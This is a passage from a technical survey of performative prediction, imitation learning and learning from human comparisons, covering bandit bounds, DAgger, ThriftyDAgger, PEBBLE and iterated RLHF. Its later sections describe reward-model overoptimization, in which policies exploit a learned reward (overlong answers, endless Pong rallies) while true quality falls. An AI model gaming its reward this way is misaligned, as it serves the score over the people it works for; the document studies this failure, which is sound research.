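An ordinary *Lipschitz bandit*, which assumes only that similar arms have similar payoffs, must start from the loss of the deployed model:

PR(θ) − (L_θ + L_zε)‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ PR(θ) + (L_θ + L_zε)‖θ − θ′‖

The extra constant L_θ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the parameters when the data stay the same. The performative bounds do not need it, because the developer can compute that part of the change.

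In the football example, let θ lie between 0 and 3 and ignore noise, so that L_z is 3, L_θ is 2 and L_zε is 0.75. Deploying θ = 1 gives an average interest of 1.25, and on those data θ = 2 would have a loss of −0.5. The performative risk of θ = 2 must therefore lie between −1.25 and 0.25, and its true value is −1. A Lipschitz bandit that used only the deployed model's loss of −0.75 could bound this risk no more tightly than between −3.5 and 2.

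Narrower bounds let the developer reject models without deploying them. Deploying θ = 2 gives a loss of −1, and the same data put a lower bound of −0.75 on the loss of θ = 3, so θ = 3 cannot be optimal. This single deployment rules out every value above 2.5. In a Lipschitz bandit, one deployment cannot rule out any model, because the lower bound it sets for every other model is below the loss just observed.

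### The algorithm and its regret

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn these bounds into an algorithm that works in phases:

1. Set an error tolerance, which halves with each new phase. Choose a grid of models such that every remaining candidate is within tolerance/(L_zε) of one of them.
2. Pick a grid model at random and deploy it for long enough to estimate the loss of every candidate on its data to within the tolerance.
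3. Update the bounds, and discard each candidate whose lower bound is above the lowest upper bound by more than twice the tolerance.
4. Remove grid models that have no remaining candidates nearby. Return to step 2 until the grid is empty, and then begin the next phase.

The algorithm may deploy a model already known to be poor if the resulting data would help evaluate similar models. This is exploration in the ordinary bandit sense, but it is used to learn how the data respond to the deployed model rather than to measure each model's reward.

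Regret here is the sum, over all deployments, of the deployed model's performative risk minus that of the optimal model. For T deployments and losses between 0 and 1, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a bound that, without constants and logarithms, is of the order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_zε)^(d/(d+2))

The *zooming dimension* d describes how quickly the number of nearly optimal models that the learner must tell apart grows as the tolerance shrinks. It is at most the number of parameters. The standard algorithm for Lipschitz bandits, which Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2008, has a bound of the order

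T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_θ + L_zε)^(d/(d+2))

The table gives the value of both expressions for 10,000 deployments with L_θ = 1. It uses the same d for both, although d is often smaller for the new algorithm.

| Dimension d | Strength of response L_zε | With performative feedback | Lipschitz bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 416 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 781 | 5,025 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 4,642 |

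As the performative effect shrinks to zero, only the √T term remains. The data are then the same whichever model is deployed, so one deployment is enough to evaluate every model, up to sampling noise. In the football example, a tolerance of 0.25 requires a grid of five models, so that every candidate is within 0.33 of one of them. If the response were a tenth as strong, that distance would be 3.3 and one model would cover the whole range. A Lipschitz bandit would still have to try many models, because it does not use the data to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the response.

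The full bound also grows with the complexity of the class of models, because the estimates must hold for every candidate at once. For a very complex class, it can be worse than the Lipschitz bound. The algorithm also needs L_z and ε in advance, and a company that updates its model weekly would take about 192 years to reach 10,000 deployments.

Knowing the form of the response makes the search much faster. Jagadeesan and colleagues also study *location families*, in which the parameters shift the data linearly, as in the football example. Average interest there is 1 at θ = 0 and 1.5 at θ = 2. Because the response is linear, these two observations determine its slope, 0.25, and therefore the risk of every other model. The regret is of order √T even when the response is strong, but this guarantee depends on the response being linear.

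### When only the realised loss is visible

Sometimes a developer learns how well the deployed model did but doesn't see the data it was evaluated on. For example, a shop may know its weekly profit but not what each customer wanted. The developer then can't score other models on the same data and has to rely on the wider Lipschitz bounds, unless the problem has more structure.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, show that if the performative risk is convex, a method that deploys two nearby models at each step and compares their losses has regret of order √N. Here N is the total number of people on whom the developer has tested a model.

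Their main result covers cases where performative risk is convex in the parameters of the data distribution but not in the model's parameters. For example, if a model with parameter θ makes a coin land heads with probability θ², the risk might be convex in that probability but not in θ. The algorithm searches over target distributions and, for each target, looks for a model that produces it. Its total regret over N people grows as N^(5/6), so halving the average regret per person takes 64 times as many people, compared with four times as many at the √N rate.

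Despite the title, this second algorithm needs samples as well as realised losses. It uses the samples to estimate the KL divergence between the current distribution and the target. It addresses non-convexity, but a developer who sees only the loss still cannot use it.

### Populations that respond slowly

The distribution map assumes that deploying the same model always leads to the same data, whatever came before. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adjust to a new scoring model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) therefore replaced the map with a *transition map*, which gives the next distribution as a function of both the deployed model and the current distribution:

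Qₜ = Tr(θₜ, Qₜ₋₁)

A model and a distribution form a stable pair if the distribution no longer changes under the model and no other model does better on that distribution. The long-run optimum is the model with the lowest loss once the population has finished adjusting to it.

Memory can make a good model look bad in a short test. Suppose interest in football moves only 10% of the way each week towards 1 + 0.25θ, and the recommender switches from the stable model to θ = 2. After one week, interest has risen from 1.33 to 1.35, and the loss has worsened from −0.89 to −0.70. The new model is better in the long run, but its loss does not fall below the old model's until the eleventh week. A short test could also make a model look better than it is, if the model gains at first and does harm later.

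Retraining also converges more slowly. If the recommender retrains every week, the gap to the stable model shrinks by 7.5% per round instead of 75%. A developer who saw such small changes might conclude that the model had stabilised while the gap was still large.

### Policies that change their environment

Reinforcement learning adds sequences of decisions, in which the policy acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the policy acts again. In *performative reinforcement learning*, which Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced in 2023, deploying a policy can change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Self-driving cars, for example, may change how pedestrians behave around them. A policy is stable if it is the best policy for the environment it creates. It is optimal if it earns at least as much reward in that environment as any other policy would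 earn in the environment it would create.

Early methods looked for stable policies by retraining. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) describe their method as the first guaranteed to approach an optimal policy in polynomial time. It makes small random changes to the current policy in opposite directions, deploys each variant, and measures the reward each earns in the environment that results. The differences in reward show which way to move the policy, and they include the policy's effect on its environment, which retraining ignores. In Chen and Huang's simulation, the method found better policies than retraining did.

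The guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly, every state to come up often enough, and a bonus for random behaviour that is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. The bonus changes the objective, so the policy is optimal for reward plus randomness rather than reward alone. If the transitions respond too strongly, no bonus is large enough. The number of policy evaluations also grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations, each with a policy running in the real environment.

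Mixtures remove the need for a smooth response in prediction, and Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether they can do the same in reinforcement learning. The answer depends on the kind of stability. A mixture is *globally stable* if no other policy would earn more, on average, in the environments the mixture creates. It is *locally stable* if no change of actions looks worthwhile when states are weighted by how often the deployed policies visit them.

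Mandal separates the two with a chain of stages that a policy must survive to collect a reward. At each stage the policy picks between two actions, one that is safe and one that ends the run with some probability. The same action is safe at every stage, and the environment sets it to whichever one leaves the deployed policy worse off.

Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action fails 20% of the time. A mixture of policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, with slight tilts that make each action the safe one half the time, survives each stage with a probability of about 90% and all ten with a probability of about 35%. Always taking the first action at a single stage would not help, because that action is safe only half the time. But taking it at every stage would guarantee survival in one environment and give an 11% chance in the other, or about 55% on average. The mixture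 is therefore almost exactly locally stable but far from globally stable. Mandal proves that every mixture in this example falls short of global stability by at least one-sixteenth of the value of certain survival.

Local stability is always achievable. Mandal's algorithm raises the probability of actions that have done well, with more weight on frequently visited states, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for any response, however abrupt. For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities never move more than a distance ε_P from some fixed reference. The shortfall then falls to a floor of at most

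discount × ε_P / (1 − discount)³

where the discount is the weight of a reward one step later. With a discount of 0.9 and ε_P of only 0.01, this floor is 9, while the highest possible total reward is 10. The guarantee is therefore nearly empty unless the environment hardly moves or the policy looks only a few steps ahead.

Mandal also says that a floor proportional to ε_P is unavoidable for a learner that sees only its own trajectories. The supporting theorem covers only learners with a limited number of trajectories (at most 8,333 in an example with 20 actions and ε_P of 0.01), so it does not rule out a better result with more data.

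### Where the assumptions fail

Most of the guarantees for a single model require the data to respond smoothly to the model's parameters. But people rarely see the parameters, and two neural networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead. This removes a difficulty that comes only from measuring change in parameters, but the data can still change abruptly when decisions depend on a threshold. For example, PredPol's maps showed a fixed number of squares, so a tiny change in two scores could move a patrol from one square to another. The section on repeated human feedback considers whether a small change in a reward model can affect a language model as abruptly.

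A developer also cannot easily measure ε. Comparing the data from two deployments gives only a lower bound, because the data might differ more between some untested pair of models, and the bounds of Jagadeesan and colleagues need an upper limit on ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Experiments use invented responses, sometimes added to real records. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, used real credit data but assumed a formula for how applicants would alter their details.

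The method also requires a known loss that applies to any model. This is reasonable for a credit score, because a record of whether a customer repaid can test any model's prediction about that customer. But a judgement that one chatbot's answer was good cannot be used to score another chatbot, which would have written a different answer. A reward model can score that other answer, but the bounds then apply to the reward model's score, not to the quality people would perceive.

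Scarce labels cause the most trouble. An example z usually consists of an input and its correct label, and both are needed to calculate another model's loss. Deploying a model produces inputs automatically, but obtaining the labels may take money or time. As Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. By then it may have deployed several other models, and the labels would describe a population that no longer exists. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the deployed model determines which labels are missing.

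Labelling even a random sample of outputs, rather than all of them, weakens the guarantees. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm, the time needed to test each grid model is inversely proportional to the number of complete examples per deployment. If a team labels only 1 output in 100, each test takes 100 times as long, and a poor model may be in use the whole time. The √T term in the regret bound grows tenfold, and the other term roughly triples if the zooming dimension is 2.

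Rare items are harder still, because the estimates have to hold for every candidate model, including those that differ from the current one only on rare items. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is of a given kind, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Choosing more of these items to label would help, but the labelled set would no longer be a random sample from D(θ), so the team would have to reweight it, as with the patrol records.

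How much the unlabelled outputs can make up for this depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, a team can combine old labels with new counts of each kind of item, provided it has labelled some items of each kind. Under concept shift, the counts may not change, so only new labels can reveal the shift, and a team that has stopped labelling a familiar kind of item will not see a shift in that kind.

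## Game and robot agents labelled on their own behaviour

Games and simulated robots allow direct tests of whether labels lose their value as an agent's policy changes. Researchers can run each new version of the agent immediately and record what it does, and they can repeat the training with labels gathered at different times. A lender, by contrast, may wait years to see how borrowers respond to a new scoring model.

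The simplest case is *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns a task by copying an expert. A computer records each *state* (the situation at one moment, such as the image on a driver's screen) and the action the expert took. In *behaviour cloning*, the policy learns to predict the action from the state, and the recorded states are treated as a fixed source of items. But once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next.

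### Why small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the total cost of a policy that departs from the expert's choice in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. If the task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

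To see why, let εₜ be the chance of a mistake at step t in the expert's states. Until its first mistake, the policy acts as the expert would, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that, the policy may be in states that the expert never visited, and it may get every remaining step wrong. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

Σ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ εₜ = T × Tε = T²ε

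One factor of T represents the chances to make a first mistake, and the other represents the steps that this mistake can spoil. If the error rate is 0.1% per step and the policy never recovers, it gets an average of about 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 for the 100-step task and 0.2 for the 200-step task.

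More expert demonstrations may not improve a policy. Ross and colleagues trained one to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart could fall off. Extra laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of how to get free when it ended up pressed against one, as it often did.

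This is endogenous covariate shift. The right action in each state stays the same, but the policy's mistakes change which states come up.

### Labels for the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy performs the task and records the states it reaches.
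3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken.
4. The researchers add the new labels to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, they keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, so that a weak early policy does not spend all its time in states that a better policy would never reach.

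The first of the guarantee's two parts concerns a policy's error rate ε in the states that it visits itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. In one run, the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. In another, the policy controls only the first t − 1 steps. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at step t. The policy's choice is wrong with probability εₜ, and a wrong action adds at most u to the cost, so adding up the differences for all T steps gives an extra cost of at most uTε. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 2, this bound is 0.2, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning.

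The other part shows that DAgger finds such a policy. Training on all the data so far is a learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero, provided the loss is strongly convex. The policies' average error, each measured in its own states, therefore approaches ε_N, the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved on the states from all N rounds. At least one policy must do as well as the average. Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures, described in the previous section, depend on the same argument. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the sequence contains a policy whose cost is at most

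the expert's cost + uTε_N + a constant

This result assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows with u²T². The expert's share of control must also fall towards zero. Neural networks do not generally have strongly convex losses, so the guarantee is at best a guide for them.

If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for behaviour cloning. The error ε_N is measured over a wider range of states than the expert's demonstrations cover. A simple policy may be able to copy the expert on a normal lap but not in every awkward position, and then ε_N stays high however many labels the expert provides.

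In the racing game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In Super Mario Bros., the basic version travelled an average of 2,980 units through stages about 4,250 units long. A version that halved the expert's share of control each round reached 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the basic version collected too many early examples of Mario stuck in the same place. If so, this was a mild case of label concentration, in which a weak policy filled the dataset with its own most common failure.

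The benefit was smaller when the policy had little influence on its inputs. In a handwriting test, a program read words one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### Rationing the expert's time

DAgger needs an expert label for every state the policy visits. In the Mario experiment, a planning program with full access to the game's internal state supplied 5,000 labels per round. A person could not supply labels at that rate for long, so later methods collect expert labels for only some states.

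Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let a robot hand control to a person when either of two measures is high:

- *Novelty* is the disagreement among several policies trained on different random resamples of the person's data. It is high in unfamiliar states.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the current policy will reach its goal, with later success counting for less. It can be high in familiar states that demand precision, such as when a robot is about to lower a ring over a peg.

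The person chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps. The method then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited would exceed it. Once the person takes control, they keep it until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the estimated risk is below its median. After each episode, the method updates both the policy and the risk estimate, so the estimate describes the current policy.

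Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg. They compared it with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches constantly and decides when to step in, and with SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which request help when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the person's. The table shows averages for successful training episodes and the final policy's success rate without help.

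| Method | Handovers to the person | Human actions | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger used fewer handovers than HG-DAgger but more than twice as many human actions. Whether this is thrifty depends on the cost of an interruption. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

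handovers × (L + actions per handover)

where L is the time lost in switching, counted in time steps. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if L is more than about 38 steps, in a task that lasts at most 175. The formula leaves out the effort of constant watching, which HG-DAgger requires.

The extra human actions may also explain part of the higher success rate, since they gave the policy more examples. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the version without the novelty measure used 35.1 actions and succeeded only 49 times. The method also slightly exceeded its budget. Novelty triggered a handover in 1.15% of time steps and risk in 0.79%, each close to 1% but nearly 2% together.

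The case for ThriftyDAgger is stronger when one person supervises several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger. They also completed 5.1 with HG-DAgger, although people using it did nothing but watch the robots. ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest human actions of the four methods tested.

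### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

All these methods need an expert who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. They trained the robot to do this repeatedly using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

People compared pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and usually took three to five seconds to decide. They made 700 comparisons for each standard robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Their choices trained a reward model, called a reward predictor in the paper.

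Christiano and colleagues fitted three predictors, each to a different random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and chose among them by how much the predictors disagreed.

### What happened when all the labels came early

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. In these tests, a program answered the comparisons using the task's true score, so human error played no role. One version gathered all its comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, and it performed poorly even though its labels were correct and about as numerous as the full method's.

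In Pong, this version sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent encountered changed during training.

Early clips probably contain many lost points and few won ones, because an untrained player misses the ball constantly and almost never scores. A predictor can learn from them that losing a point is bad but has little chance to learn that winning one is good. If it assigns −1 to a lost point and 0 to everything else, an endless rally and a 21–0 victory both receive a total of 0, so the reward does not favour scoring over prolonging the rally. A few comparisons between rallies and winning shots would probably correct the predictor, but such clips become common only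 after the policy has improved.

The experiment is strong evidence that labelling should continue as the policy changes, a practice that language-model developers also adopted. It doesn't show that the rate of labelling should be constant. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons before training began and then gradually slowed down, reaching half the initial rate after two million frames. In their B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues used a later algorithm to compare constant, falling and rising rates, and found little difference on most tasks. All three schedules spread labels over training, which seems to matter more than the exact timing.

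Labels can also bunch together because of when people work. On the Atari games, agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer perfect comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the contractors' uneven pace may be one reason. Labels that arrive in a short burst all describe what the policy was doing at that moment.

For the games, the predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that recent labels would carry enough weight. This is a sliding window like those in the bandit section, though the old comparisons were still correct. With 5,500 comparisons in total, the newest 500 would make up 9% of the training data without the window and 17% with it. DAgger instead keeps every label, because its guarantee depends on doing well across the states from all rounds.

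### Old rewards attached to stored experience

In the Pong experiment, the policy changed while the reward predictor stayed the same, but a problem also arises when the predictor changes and the agent's records do not.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms are *off-policy*, meaning they can learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy. They store each experience in a *replay buffer*, as a record of the state, the action, the next state and the reward, and train on it many times. When the reward comes from a predictor, each record keeps the reward that the predictor gave at the time. Suppose an early predictor gave 0.9 for hopping on one leg and a later one, trained on more comparisons, gives 0.2. If half the stored records of hopping are from before the change, the agent trains on an average reward of 0.55 for hopping.

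Christiano and colleagues limited this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which train on recent experience and then discard it. These algorithms are less affected by changing rewards but need far more experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the stored experience and recalculated all its rewards each time they updated the predictor. This needs no extra human labels, because the predictor can score any stored moment.

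The stored rewards are subject to concept shift, because the same action in the same state should now receive a different reward. Relabelling replaces the outdated values instead of diluting them with new ones. But it does not update the human comparisons, so if people's standards have changed, the new rewards will still reflect their old choices.

PEBBLE also changes how training begins. A random policy produces clips that are similar and hard to judge, so the agent first explores for 10,000 steps, earning a reward for reaching states unlike those already in its buffer. The first human comparisons then cover a wider range of behaviour.

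PEBBLE matched an agent trained directly on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks, using 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew that reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method fell short of its own counterpart trained directly on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and the initial exploration improved it further. Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested the two changes separately only on this task, so the size of each effect elsewhere is less certain.

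### Which comparisons to request

Late labels are valuable partly because they cover new behaviour. Choosing the comparisons about which the predictor is most uncertain may be one way to find such behaviour, but the evidence for it is mixed. As noted in the first section, Christiano and colleagues' disagreement rule did worse than random selection in some tasks. Resolving a disagreement between predictors may not change what the policy does. The rule also misses errors that all the predictors share, a problem discussed in a later section for language models.

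PEBBLE usually selects pairs in which each clip's predicted chance of being preferred is closest to 50%. On the four-legged walker, both this rule and selecting by disagreement did better than random selection, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. The B-Pref benchmark confirmed the advantage on the four-legged walker and found that selecting diverse clips was no better than choosing at random. Uncertain pairs were more often ties but still led to better policies.

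These benchmarks mostly use simulated teachers, which can be more reliable than people. When Lee and colleagues made the teacher give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the algorithms often performed badly. This matters for any rule that favours close calls, since people are more likely to make mistakes on them.

A more recent method, from *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), favours clips that look promising as well as uncertain. It trains several models of the environment and the reward, and plans actions with a high predicted reward or an uncertain outcome. It then scores pairs of clips from the replay buffer and sends the highest-scoring pairs for labelling.

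On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the full method averaged a success rate of 76.1% over the course of training. Without its rule for choosing comparisons, the rate was 69.3%, and without both that rule and all the uncertainty bonuses it was 62.6%. The selection rule helped on all ten tasks, but more than a third of the total gain came from one of them, in which the robot sweeps an object into a hole. The versions with parts removed had only five runs per task, and results on the harder tasks varied widely between runs. Nabail and colleagues report that, on difficult tasks, their rule beat choosing comparisons by disagreement or by closeness to 50%. Choosing by closeness to 50% had worked well on the four-legged walker, but its success rate at opening a door was only 0.1%.

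Favouring promising clips while the policy is still changing is plausibly useful because the policy will soon produce more of whatever the predictor scores highly. Labelling those clips can reveal an inflated score before the policy acts on it. But the published selection formula matches this reasoning only loosely. For each pair, it adds the mean and standard deviation of the predictors' estimates of the probability that the first clip wins. If three predictors give 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, the score is about 1.00. If they give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it is at most 0.8. The formula therefore ranks a pair on which the predictors agree above one on which they disagree, and swapping the clips in the first pair would cut its score to about 0.02. It also gives a high score to a pair of bad clips if the first is clearly less bad.

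The gain in success may be real, but the experiments do not establish that labelling promising behaviour caused it. Also, the labels came from the true reward, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 comparisons per task, so it is unclear how well the rule would work with human judges.

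## Repeated rounds of human feedback for language models

The Pong agent in the previous section learned from early comparisons that probably contained few winning shots. Reward models for language models develop a similar gap in their training data, because the policy soon writes answers unlike any that reviewers compared. Developers can collect new comparisons, but they must then decide what to do with the old ones.

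### Why scores and quality come apart

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length and equals x − x²/6, where x is the length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 300 words and then falls. The first policy writes answers of 100 to 200 words, so reviewers rightly prefer longer ones. A reward model that can only fit a straight line then learns that each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to quality.

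| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

In one example, a reward model ranks every pair of answers from the first policy correctly, but as training makes the answers longer, the score keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length as an example and reports that policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

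Random error in the scores would not cause this decline. If the score equals quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, then on average half of any rise in the score is a real improvement. The policy's quality rises less than its score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers.

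*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure, in which the reward model gradually loses its ability to tell the new policy's answers apart. A training run can look healthy throughout. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline, and the policy may produce wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful.

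### Measuring overoptimization

Measuring the decline with human reviewers would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a *gold reward model* with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

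The gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants, and a larger b means an earlier decline. A similar formula described *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

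More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They could not find a simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of quality, the gain in quality is at most

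σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

With p = 1, raising M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the logarithm from 9.9 to 12.2 nats and the limit on quality by only 11%. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. These experiments used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of answers. Their KL values are not comparable with those from reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further for the same gain.

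The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. Fresh rounds break this assumption, because earlier labels have already steered the policy towards answers that score well. The slow logarithmic growth therefore applies to labels collected all at once, and repeated rounds might do better.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much better. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. After k equal rounds, the gold score is then

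R(d) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

With k rounds, the peak of this curve is k times as high as with one round and occurs at k² times the KL divergence, so four rounds would quadruple the best possible gain. Gao and colleagues say that this cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and they left the assumptions for others to test.

### Weekly comparisons at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already tried repeated rounds of human feedback. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, and they suspected that the comparisons contained too few good answers. They therefore used their best policy to write new answers, asked crowdworkers to compare them, and mixed the results with the existing data. They then trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process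 about once a week.

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the range of answers in new comparisons. To limit this, Bai and colleagues collected answers from several versions of the policy at once, including versions from earlier rounds.

Their main evidence is a controlled comparison of two 52-billion-parameter policies. The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The second learned from about 15,000 comparisons of each of three kinds: early answers, answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, and answers from policies trained in repeated rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The two training sets were about the same size, so extra data cannot explain the result. But the experiment did not separate the effect of repeated rounds from that of best-of-n sampling, or test whether discarding the old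 comparisons would have been even better.

Later labels may also be harder to learn from. The final reward model matched people's choices in 74% of test comparisons between early answers, 70% of those between best-of-n answers and 67% of those between answers from the repeatedly trained policies. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. If reviewers also disagree more about better answers, each new label provides less information.

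Researchers collecting fresh comparisons also have to ask the right question. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two answers. From these labels, the policy learned what to avoid but not how to respond well. Many early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, so Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best answer in future.

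### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds under controlled conditions. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A 7-billion-parameter gold model took the place of human reviewers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some tests, 160 million. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

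1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model learns from the comparisons.
4. The policy trains against the reward for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty of strength 0.0001.

During training, Wolf and colleagues regularly scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds, but managed only four for the setup that used just the newest comparisons and reward model and restarted from the original policy.

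They varied three choices between rounds:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Only the newest, all so far, or an equal sample from each round |
| Reward for the policy | The newest model's score, the average or lowest score of all models so far, or the score of one model with their averaged parameters |
| Starting point for the policy | The original policy, the latest policy, or a blend |

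Sampling equally from each round kept the total number of comparisons constant, so the reward model in the fourth round learned from about 250 comparisons from each round. Pooling all the comparisons gave it 4,000 in total.

### Pooling or discarding old comparisons

Pooling worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy collapsed and its gold score fell below zero, while fourth-round policies stayed above zero with all three ways of choosing comparisons.

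In the version that used only the newest comparisons, the fourth-round reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, yet the policy did not collapse. The number of labels cannot explain this difference, so the benefit must have come from labelling different answers. The contrast with the first round was large, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four seeds.

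The equal sample did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so replacing about three-quarters of the newest labels with older ones did no harm in the fourth round. This suggests that pooling did better mainly because it used more labels, not because it had a better mix of old and new. The first round also had only half the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. That threshold may not apply to a different experiment, but extra labels are likely to help most when there are so few. A company with a million comparisons might gain much less from keeping the oldest ones.

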